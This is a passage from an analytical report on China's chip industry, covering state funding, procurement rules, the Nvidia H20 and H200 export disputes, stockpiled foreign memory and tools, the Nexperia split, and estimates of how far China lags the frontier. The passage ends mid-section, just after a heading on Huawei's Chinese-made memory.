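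For example, in May 2020 the second phase of the national chip fund and a Shanghai city fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in the subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced production lines. SMIC's stake fell from 50.1% to 38.5%, with state funds holding the rest, but SMIC kept control. The deal let SMIC expand without borrowing, while the state took most of the risk. Equity suits a new factory better than loans because the factory may lose money for years before it can pay interest.

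| Phase | Capital, billion yuan | Main shareholders | Main purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2014 | 139 | Finance ministry, China Development Bank's investment arm, China Tobacco | Stakes in SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC, AMEC and Naura; help for JCET's purchase of STATS ChipPAC |
| Two, 2019 | 204 | The same three, plus investors owned by Shanghai, Wuhan, Chengdu and other local governments | SMIC's new factories, CXMT, YMTC |
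| Three, 2024 | 344 | Finance ministry (60), six big state banks (114 together), China Development Bank's investment arm (36) | Few published so far |

About two-thirds of the first phase of the state's Big Fund went to chip factories and only about 6% to tools and materials. That made sense while Chinese factories could buy foreign machines. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the third phase would focus on lithography and design software. The third phase's first publicly known investment, in September 2025, was up to 450 million yuan in a Piotech subsidiary that makes hybrid bonding machines.

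The banks investing in the third phase expected to pay in their capital over ten years. If every shareholder does the same, the fund will receive about 34 billion yuan a year, less than the about 53 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) that SMIC alone spent on factories and equipment in 2024.

### Local funds, taxes and listings

Provinces and cities run their own "guidance funds", which put in some public money and try to attract other investors for the rest. CSET counted 1,741 guidance funds across all industries in early 2020. They aimed to raise 11 trillion yuan but had raised less than half. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, counted more than 15 local chip funds, worth about $25 billion in total.

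Tax relief depends on how advanced a factory is. Under a State Council policy of August 2020, factories making chips at 28nm or below can be exempt from the standard 25% corporate income tax for ten years. Those at 65nm or below can be exempt for five years and then pay half the standard rate for another five. The period starts with the first profitable year, so earlier loss-making years don't count toward it. Designers, toolmakers and packaging companies get shorter tax holidays.

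Private investors provide a growing share of the money. Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, opened in 2019 and accepts companies that are not yet profitable. SMIC raised 53 billion yuan there in 2020. Regulators can speed up listings for favoured companies, and in 2025 the exchange approved Moore Threads' application in 88 days. These listings raise capital without a subsidy, but small investors bear much of the risk that the high share prices are unjustified.

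### Wuhan's empty factory and other failures

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) started in 2017 with a plan to spend 128 billion yuan on 14nm and 7nm production. Its founders had no experience making chips, and its private majority owner never paid in its promised capital. HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and bought an ASML scanner, which it soon pledged to a bank for a loan. About 15 billion yuan had gone into the project by the end of 2019. The district government warned of a funding gap in July 2020 and took over HSMC that November. HSMC dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021 without having made a chip.

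Similar projects failed in Nanjing, Chengdu, Jinan and Huai'an. In October 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, complained about investors with no experience, technology or talent, and said that officials who backed such projects would have to answer for them.

In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and of Lu Jun, a former head of Sino IC Capital. It soon added several of their colleagues. Investigators also detained Zhao Weiguo, who had built Tsinghua Unigroup, YMTC's former parent, with borrowed money, on which the company defaulted in 2020. In 2025 a court convicted Zhao of embezzlement and other crimes and gave him a suspended death sentence. The fund's third phase has since given part of its money to a second state-owned manager.

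Duplication is harder to punish because each local project can look reasonable on its own. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The underused data centres and near-identical toolmakers described earlier result partly from this competition between local governments.

These expensive failures don't show that state funding was a mistake overall. Hefei's government also bet on a newcomer, CXMT, at about the same time as Wuhan made its bet. But CXMT had Qimonda's technology and a founder from the chip industry, and Hefei now owns part of a very profitable company. Local officials seem to have done worst when they tried to judge a technical plan without an experienced partner.

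### How much support in total?

Estimates vary enormously because they count different things:

- A count of direct grants gives the smallest figures. The South China Morning Post found that 190 listed chip companies reported 12.1 billion yuan ($1.75 billion) of subsidies for 2022.
- The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, also tried to value cheap loans and shares. For 2014 to 2018 it estimated that 21 chip companies worldwide had received more than $50 billion. Support came to over 30% of revenue at SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup.
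- The SIA adds up whole programmes and in 2024 put Chinese incentives at $142 billion.

Suppose the state buys 10 billion yuan of shares in a factory that earns 2% a year, when a private investor would demand 10%. A total based on the size of state programmes would include all 10 billion yuan. The OECD's approach would count roughly the return the state gives up, 800 million yuan a year. A total of grants would include none of it, because buying shares is not a grant.

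Commitments since 2014 total roughly $175 billion. This figure adds the Big Fund's $100 billion to the SIA's 2021 figures of $25 billion for local chip funds and more than $50 billion for grants, loans and other shareholdings. It includes money that investors have yet to pay in and may count some money twice, but it leaves out tax relief and local spending since 2021. The subsidy is much smaller than this total, because the state gets valuable shares in return. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Beijing was considering another 200 to 500 billion yuan.

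### Which purchasing rules are public?

Funding a factory doesn't make customers trust its products, so the Chinese state also uses rules to find buyers. Some of these rules are published, while others are "window guidance", in which officials privately tell companies what to do.

| Date | Instruction | Legal form and source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying Micron's products | Published decision of the internet regulator |
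| December 2023 | Government offices should buy computers with approved processors, all from Chinese companies | Published standards and list |
| March 2024 | Chinese chips should exceed 50% in Shanghai's AI data centres by 2025 | Published city plan |
| August 2025 | The 50% share applies to public data centres nationwide | Unpublished; South China Morning Post |
| August 2025 | Companies should avoid Nvidia's H20, especially for government work | Unpublished; Bloomberg |
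| September 2025 | Big internet companies must stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D | Unpublished; Financial Times |
| November 2025 | State-funded data centres may not use foreign AI chips | Unpublished; Reuters |
| December 2025 | Huawei's and Cambricon's accelerators join a government procurement list | List not public; Financial Times |
| December 2025 | New chip factories should buy at least half their tools in China | Unpublished; Reuters |
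| July 2026 | Companies may buy some H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference | Unpublished; The Information |

According to Reuters, the November 2025 ban required data centres less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Under the tool rule, a chipmaker seeking a permit to build or expand a plant has to show from its procurement tenders that half the equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short.

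Unpublished rules are easy to change and harder to challenge under world trade law, which leaves governments fairly free to choose what they buy themselves but not to tell private companies where to buy. Outsiders can't tell from press reports how widely officials enforce these rules. The reports about Nvidia's chips are among the more credible because they match Nvidia's sales figures.

### How Washington and Beijing both blocked the H20

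President Trump lifted the April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip in July, after meeting the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August the administration said Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese buyers if it gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. At the end of that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation implementing this (Fortune, 2025).

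By then Beijing was objecting too. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had back doors. The private warnings to buyers followed. Nvidia had estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 if the political problems went away. It sold only about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call.

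### The H200s that stopped in Hong Kong

In December 2025 Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that Trump called the payment a tariff. The chips go from TSMC in Taiwan to the United States, where they incur the 25%, and then to China. This route is probably meant to avoid the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

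By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But Beijing required the NDRC's permission for every purchase, and in mid-July an American trade official told Congress that very few chips had shipped. Beijing then relented slightly, and ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Chinese regulators wanted most of them kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

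By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Scarcity had pushed the price of an eight-chip H200 server on the mainland above 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one source in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them but did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent, Reuters reported. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, those sales would equal 96,000 H200s. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them.

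Both Beijing and Washington had given Nvidia reasons to stop shipping chips to China. Beijing was refusing large imports, and American investigators were examining Nvidia's compliance with export rules. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over personal relationships, including one with a former executive of a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. He returned on 23 November with Trump's support, but the shipments did not resume. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, also want tighter controls, and analysts in *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expect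 them to clash with the White House more openly.

Weaker chips may still reach China. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a list price of over $35 billion. That is almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter. But these are orders, not deliveries, and Beijing stopped purchases of a similar card in 2025.

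### Does forced demand help or hurt?

One argument for forcing companies to buy Chinese chips is that the chips improve as more are made and used. A factory that processes more wafers finds more causes of defects, and a chip with more users gets better software. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found that the cost of making memory chips fell by about 20% each time a company's cumulative output doubled. Companies also learned about three times as much from their own output as from the same amount made by a competitor. If AI chips are similar, China loses some of the benefit by dividing its orders among so many designers.

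Software may gain even more. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, argues in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that Nvidia will lose much of CUDA's advantage once customers can run their models reliably on other chips. Huang has a similar concern but draws the opposite policy conclusion, telling the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology. If he is right, Beijing has a good reason to keep that technology out.

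But forced demand can't help a factory learn much if it already sells everything it makes. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not meet domestic demand for AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026). During such a shortage, blocking the purchase of an Nvidia H200 mostly leaves a Chinese laboratory with less computing power or a higher bill, without increasing Huawei's output of Ascend chips.

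The Hong Kong stockpile amounts to 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. Beijing was therefore keeping out computing power equal to roughly 80% of Huawei's expected 2026 output while Chinese laboratories complained of shortages.

The tool rule is easier to defend because it gives Chinese toolmakers access to working factories, as AMEC and Naura had at YMTC, where it helped them. The rule lowers yields in some new factories, but officials limit the damage by granting exceptions for advanced production lines, where it would be worst.

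Under Beijing's reported compromise of July 2026, Nvidia's accelerators go to training, where switching away from them is hardest, while inference gives Huawei and its competitors plenty of real users. This is sensible in principle, but officials planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, according to The Information, and far fewer are known to have reached the mainland. Chen thinks companies' existing H20s and H200s can sustain current operations for another six to 12 months, but expanding clusters for the next flagship models will be harder.

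Beijing's best argument is that American licences are unreliable. Washington restricted the H20, allowed it again and then offered the H200, all within eight months, and Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips less than a year later. A laboratory that had designed its next training cluster around those chips would now need another plan. This risk justifies funding an alternative, but laboratories could train models on the chips already in Hong Kong while it is developed.

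## What does the industry still get from abroad?

China's AI chip industry still gets memory, machines, materials and know-how from abroad. TSMC probably made the dies in most of the Ascend accelerators that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 accelerators use foreign HBM, much of it bought before the December 2024 export controls. Those stocks are running out, but Chinese factories will need foreign machines and spare parts for many years.

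### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, but the Chinese chip designer Sophgo could still place orders there. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei obtained roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers through Sophgo in 2024. TechInsights exposed the route that autumn by taking apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and finding a TSMC die. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7nm or better to China, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

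Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. Heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, counted nearly three million that matched Sophgo's design. TrendForce reports that CSIS's sources put the figure at over two million, which would be enough for a million 910Cs with two dies each.

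Patel and colleagues also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. These shipments needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. The TSMC dies alone could therefore have covered both years, although SMIC was also making Ascend dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

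TSMC still helps Huawei indirectly by making phone processors for Xiaomi and Oppo, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei itself was still using shell companies in 2025 to get network switches and server processors from TSMC, but this is less well documented than the Sophgo case. The January 2025 rule on foundries should make such orders harder to place. In August 2026, however, a member of Congress was still calling on the government to enforce chipmakers' customer checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

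### Thirteen million stacks of memory

The HBM controls of 2 December 2024 did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Chinese buyers had expected them for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which shipped 7 million of those in the last month before the deadline. Samsung had plenty of unsold HBM because it had struggled to sell it to Western accelerator companies.

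A 910C uses eight HBM stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. In October 2025 TechInsights found TSMC dies and an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in several 910Cs, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The teardown covered only a few chips, but it is physical evidence, while the totals are estimates.

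Patel and colleagues expected China to use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the stock lasted into 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, including those lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. Smuggled memory used in 2025 saved enough of the stock for another 150,000, which gives the 430,000 in this table of Epoch AI's estimates for 2026:

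| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the old stock |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chips with foreign memory make up 34% of the units but about 43% of the computing power, because the 910C is rated higher than the 950. Once the old stock is gone, Huawei will need much more Chinese HBM just to maintain its output.

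Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, because CXMT could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is close to that, but total output rose, mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM.

Huawei does not name the supplier of its own-brand HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) said that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, but Morgan Stanley has since reported that CXMT began volume production that month. A teardown of a Huawei 950DT could show where its memory comes from.

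Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up part of the shortfall. American rules treat HBM sold on its own and HBM inside a packaged chip differently, and smugglers have exploited the difference, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. Epoch AI estimated the smuggled volume from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the estimate highly speculative.

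Prices suggest that smuggled memory is scarce. In November 2026, Huawei was reportedly telling some customers to find their own HBM, and a Shenzhen broker quoted about $4,000, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). If that price is for one stack, eight stacks for an Ascend 960DT would cost $32,000, more than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a complete 950DT.

American prosecutors have concentrated on finished chips. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said on 16 November that they had charged 17 people over semiconductors worth billions of dollars, in six investigations since President Trump took office.

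### Foreign machines and the parts they need

A US House committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese customers bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading foreign toolmakers in 2024, or 39% of those companies' sales. ASML's revenue from China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024. China accounted for about a third of its machine sales in 2025, and ASML expected that share to fall to roughly a fifth in 2026.

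Much of this buying was stockpiling. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to order years' worth of machines. In March 2026 TechInsights found that China's equipment imports were still growing, though more slowly, and were increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing.

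Some machines reached SMIC illegally. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over 56 unlicensed shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million (Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, 2026). The settlement also covered its South Korean subsidiary (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports*, 2026).

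That penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. Under the same rule, TSMC could owe about $1 billion for the Sophgo wafers. Other companies' penalties have been much smaller relative to their sales. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for selling Huawei over $1.1 billion of hard drives, and Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million of sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*).

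A stockpiled scanner still needs replacement laser chambers, recalibration of its stages and lenses, and software updates. ASML needs Dutch licences to supply spare parts and updates for its restricted scanners. China has partly worked around this requirement. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML scanners with stages, lenses and sensors bought second-hand abroad. Without ASML's help, SMIC's scanners would probably lose accuracy and spend more time out of use, so a service ban would reduce its output gradually.

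Chinese HBM also depends on imported machines. Epoch AI lists Japan's DISCO as a leading supplier of the tools that thin and cut the wafers, and Tokyo Electron among the suppliers of the tools that etch the vertical holes. It found few export controls on DISCO's machines and none on Tokyo Electron's etchers.

Materials are harder to stockpile than machines. The Japanese photoresist that Chinese factories depend on typically keeps for less than a year. If Japan stopped exporting it, the factories would run short within months, even if they had enough scanners.

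### Engineers from abroad

Foreign suppliers provide know-how along with their machines. Patel and colleagues write that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught CXMT individual process steps. CXMT also hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. SMIC's most important recruit was Liang Mong-song, who had led research at TSMC and then worked for Samsung. He became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017 and oversaw its 14nm and 7nm-class processes.

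Some of the former ASML engineers on the Shenzhen EUV project worked under false names. Reuters found that China had offered foreign-trained chip specialists signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

Several governments have tried to stop this flow:

- **United States.** The October 2022 licence requirement for American citizens, which also covers permanent residents, led American toolmakers to withdraw their staff from YMTC within days. The rule also forced Chinese-born executives with American passports to choose between the passport and the job. AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, had given up his American citizenship by 2025.
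- **South Korea.** In February 2025 a court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing DRAM technology to CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people. They said that one had copied hundreds of process steps by hand, which electronic security cannot prevent.
- **Taiwan.** Chinese companies need permission to recruit there, and some hide behind local or foreign front companies. In March 2025 investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa for this. Taiwan was investigating 166 cases of hidden Chinese ownership by September 2026, according to Hale (2026), in *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership*.

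These measures came late. Liang had been at SMIC for five years when the American rule took effect, and prosecutions cannot undo what an engineer has already taught colleagues. The measures can still make it harder for China to learn newer processes.

China also tries to keep its own specialists. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, and the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. Public evidence concerns AI companies more than chipmakers, so it is unclear how many chip engineers face such limits.

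Recruits from abroad cannot fill all the jobs. An industry white paper forecast that China would need about 790,000 chip workers in 2024 and fall more than 200,000 short. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years* reports that Lee Haiming of the foundry Chongqing Xinlian said in March 2026 that keeping staff remained a key constraint as foundries expanded to meet AI demand. New factories often recruit from existing ones, which spreads know-how but does not create more experienced engineers.

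### How Nexperia split in two

China has also acquired technology by buying foreign companies. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Nexperia, once part of Philips, makes simple, cheap chips that help control headlights, airbags and brakes. It made its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

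The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia. On 30 September the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, which it had last used in 1952. It accused Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Its order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year.

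Nexperia's other board members went to court the next day. They alleged that Zhang had favoured affiliated Chinese companies, according to the law firm CMS. The Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang at once. After a hearing on 7 October, it put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares but has lost control of the votes.

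China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites on 4 October. Carmakers searched for other suppliers, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026), and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. In late October Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the local managers had not paid for them. China promised to let exports resume as part of a trade deal with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Nexperia must still tell the Dutch government about transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

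The court's measures remained in force because they were independent of the order. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation. The chamber found signs that Zhang had responded to the coming sanctions by changing Nexperia's strategy without internal consultation, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

By then Nexperia had effectively split, and each half has been replacing what the other supplied. The Chinese half started trial production with wafers from Chinese manufacturers in July and August 2026. Its head said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that it expected its three main product lines to have an all-Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. The Dutch half is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

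Wingtech is also suing Nexperia for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and control of the company, and a Dongguan court has frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese subsidiary for $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million if it did. It also let the court-appointed officials look for new investors. Wingtech says the officials had proposed leaving it Nexperia's Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny they are seeking to divide Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal.

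Wingtech has lost the most. Its revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and its shares lost more than 70% of their value between January and mid-November. The Netherlands kept Nexperia's European factories and patents out of Wingtech's control, but Nexperia lost its main packaging plant. Beijing showed that it could disrupt the world's car industry, and the Dutch suspended their order after seven weeks, but Beijing could not restore Wingtech's control of Nexperia. China gains a domestic source of these chips, although it lost access to Nexperia's European wafers.

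An earlier dispute over a Nexperia factory ended more simply. Nexperia took over Newport Wafer Fab in Wales in 2021 for about £63 million. Britain ordered it to sell the plant on national security grounds in November 2022, and the American company Vishay bought it for $177 million in 2024. Britain had to separate only one factory from its owner, whereas the Dutch intervention divided a company that sent most of its European wafers to China for packaging.

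## How far behind the frontier is China's chip production?

SMIC's newest chips are about as dense as those TSMC made five years earlier. China started making HBM3E memory less than three years after the leader, but its lithography machines trail by about two decades. Its AI chip output is also small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 accelerators will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. China is catching up in memory but not in advanced logic, and the gap in total computing power will probably stay large until at least 2030.

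### How to measure a lag in years

A lag is the time between a leader reaching a milestone and China reaching the same one, so it depends on the milestone. HBM3E is a good example:

| Milestone | SK Hynix | CXMT | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First HBM3E samples or small-scale production | August 2023 | August 2026 | 3 years |
| Volume production of HBM3E | March 2024 | November 2026 | 2 years 8 months |
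| Volume production of memory that performs like SK Hynix's HBM3 | June 2022 | November 2026 | 4 years 5 months |

The Information reported CXMT's small-scale production, and Morgan Stanley gave the November date. The last row relies on one Reuters source, who said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older generation.

A first sample shows only that engineers can make the product. Volume production is better evidence, but a company with captive customers can start it with yields low enough to ruin a company that has to compete for buyers. Equal performance matters most to buyers, although it reflects the quality of the chip's design as well as its manufacturing.

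The Kirin 9030 Pro gives three different answers for logic. It is ahead of Intel in wire spacing, five years behind TSMC in density and about three years behind the best phones in performance. SemiAnalysis also considered the chip's architecture several generations behind those of Apple, Samsung and Qualcomm, according to Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

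Some estimates also reflect the speaker's interests. In September 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted permission to sell more chips to China, said the country was "nanoseconds behind". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had said in June that the company's chips were still a generation behind American ones.

### Lags by technology

| Technology | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic manufacturing | SMIC's N+3 (2025) and TSMC's N6 (2020) | 5 years | Densities from SemiAnalysis, June 2026 |
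| Logic design | Overall judgement | 2 years | ITIF, 2024 |
| DRAM process | CXMT's main process in 2026 and its 2019 equivalent | Up to 7 years | Wang and colleagues, June 2026 |
| DRAM products | DDR5 | "A couple" of years | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 |
| HBM | Volume production of HBM3E | 2 years 8 months | Morgan Stanley, December 2026 |
| NAND flash | Chips with about 290 layers | Under 1 year | TechInsights, early 2025 |
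| Lithography | First immersion scanner at a customer | About 21 years | AI Futures Project, June 2026 |
| Other tools: line-width measurement | 22nm tool in production and Intel's first 22nm chips | About 14 years | TrendForce, 2026 |
| AI chips | Ascend 950DT and Nvidia H100 | 4 years | Epoch AI, 2026 |

ITIF, an American think tank, also put the lag in high-volume production of leading-edge logic chips at about five years, according to the engineering institution IET. Some Chinese etching machines work at much newer nodes, so the figure for line-width measurement does not apply to all tools.

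Epoch AI's estimate that China is four years behind in AI chips is somewhat generous, because the 950DT matches the H100 only in memory bandwidth. Its 16-bit throughput falls between that of the H100 and that of the H100's predecessor, the 2020 A100.

China's logic chip production shows no sign of catching up with the frontier. SMIC matched the transistor density of TSMC's 2018 process in 2023 and that of TSMC's 2020 N6 process in 2025, five years behind both times. SMIC's N+4 process should match TSMC's N5, also from 2020, but Huawei may not use it in an AI accelerator until late 2028, eight years after N5. It could appear in a phone chip sooner. Epoch AI expects Huawei's accelerators to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

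China's lag in HBM is shrinking. Analysts expected CXMT to reach volume production of HBM2 in 2025, nine years after the leaders, but its lag on HBM3E is much shorter. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (January 2026) attributed delays to HBM3 partly to requirements to use domestic suppliers. It also reported that JHICC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, was producing HBM2E on a limited scale with older processes.

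China's lag in finished chips and its lag in chipmaking machines can change at different rates, because SMIC can keep improving its processes on imported scanners. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, expects the chip gap to close first. Chinese chipmakers would then still depend on imported machines.

### Where China already produces a lot

China is a large producer of ordinary memory and older logic chips. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to start 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000 but well below SK Hynix's 595,000 and Samsung's 720,000. They forecast that in 2027 CXMT will have about 17% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity but ship only 12% of the bits. That would be about 30% fewer bits per wafer than the world average, because CXMT's process is older and its yields are lower.

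YMTC's share of NAND shipments rose from just over 10% in the first quarter of 2025 to 13% in the third, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. Analysts expect a new production line in Wuhan to make YMTC the third-largest producer, behind Samsung and Japan's Kioxia.

In older logic chips, Chinese foundries ran at full capacity in the first half of 2026, raised prices and made money. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) attributes this largely to Chinese customers and says the remaining gaps are in lithography, high-end measurement and leading-edge chips.

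### Huawei's AI chips against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates output by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their rated performance. It divides each chip's 8-bit throughput by the H100's, or uses 16-bit throughput for the Ascend 910C, which has no 8-bit floating-point hardware. These are its median estimates for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
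| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 |

Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with less than a sixth of the performance. Counting every Ascend as half an H100 would understate Huawei's total, at 750,000 H100 equivalents, because the 430,000 older 910Cs count for 0.79 each. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei produces at most 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

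Nvidia's total depends heavily on sales of its newest chip, the Rubin, which counts as 8.8 H100s, compared with 2.3 for a B300. If Nvidia sold only these two chips, about a quarter would have to be Rubins to reach the average of 3.9, which is a lot for a product that arrived late in the year. If it sold only B300s, its total would be about 13 million and the gap would be about 15-fold.

The gap between Nvidia and Huawei is narrowing in the number of chips but not in computing power. Nvidia sold about 5.6 times as many chips as Huawei made in 2025 and 3.9 times as many in 2026, but the average Nvidia chip has improved much faster than the average Huawei chip.

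These ratings leave out memory, networks and software. Epoch AI thinks weaker software probably makes Huawei's real disadvantage larger, though the gap is smaller on tasks limited by memory bandwidth.

### What if Huawei had only Chinese HBM?

Much of Huawei's 2026 output uses stockpiled or smuggled memory. Epoch AI therefore also models a case with only Chinese HBM, and splits the gap into two factors:

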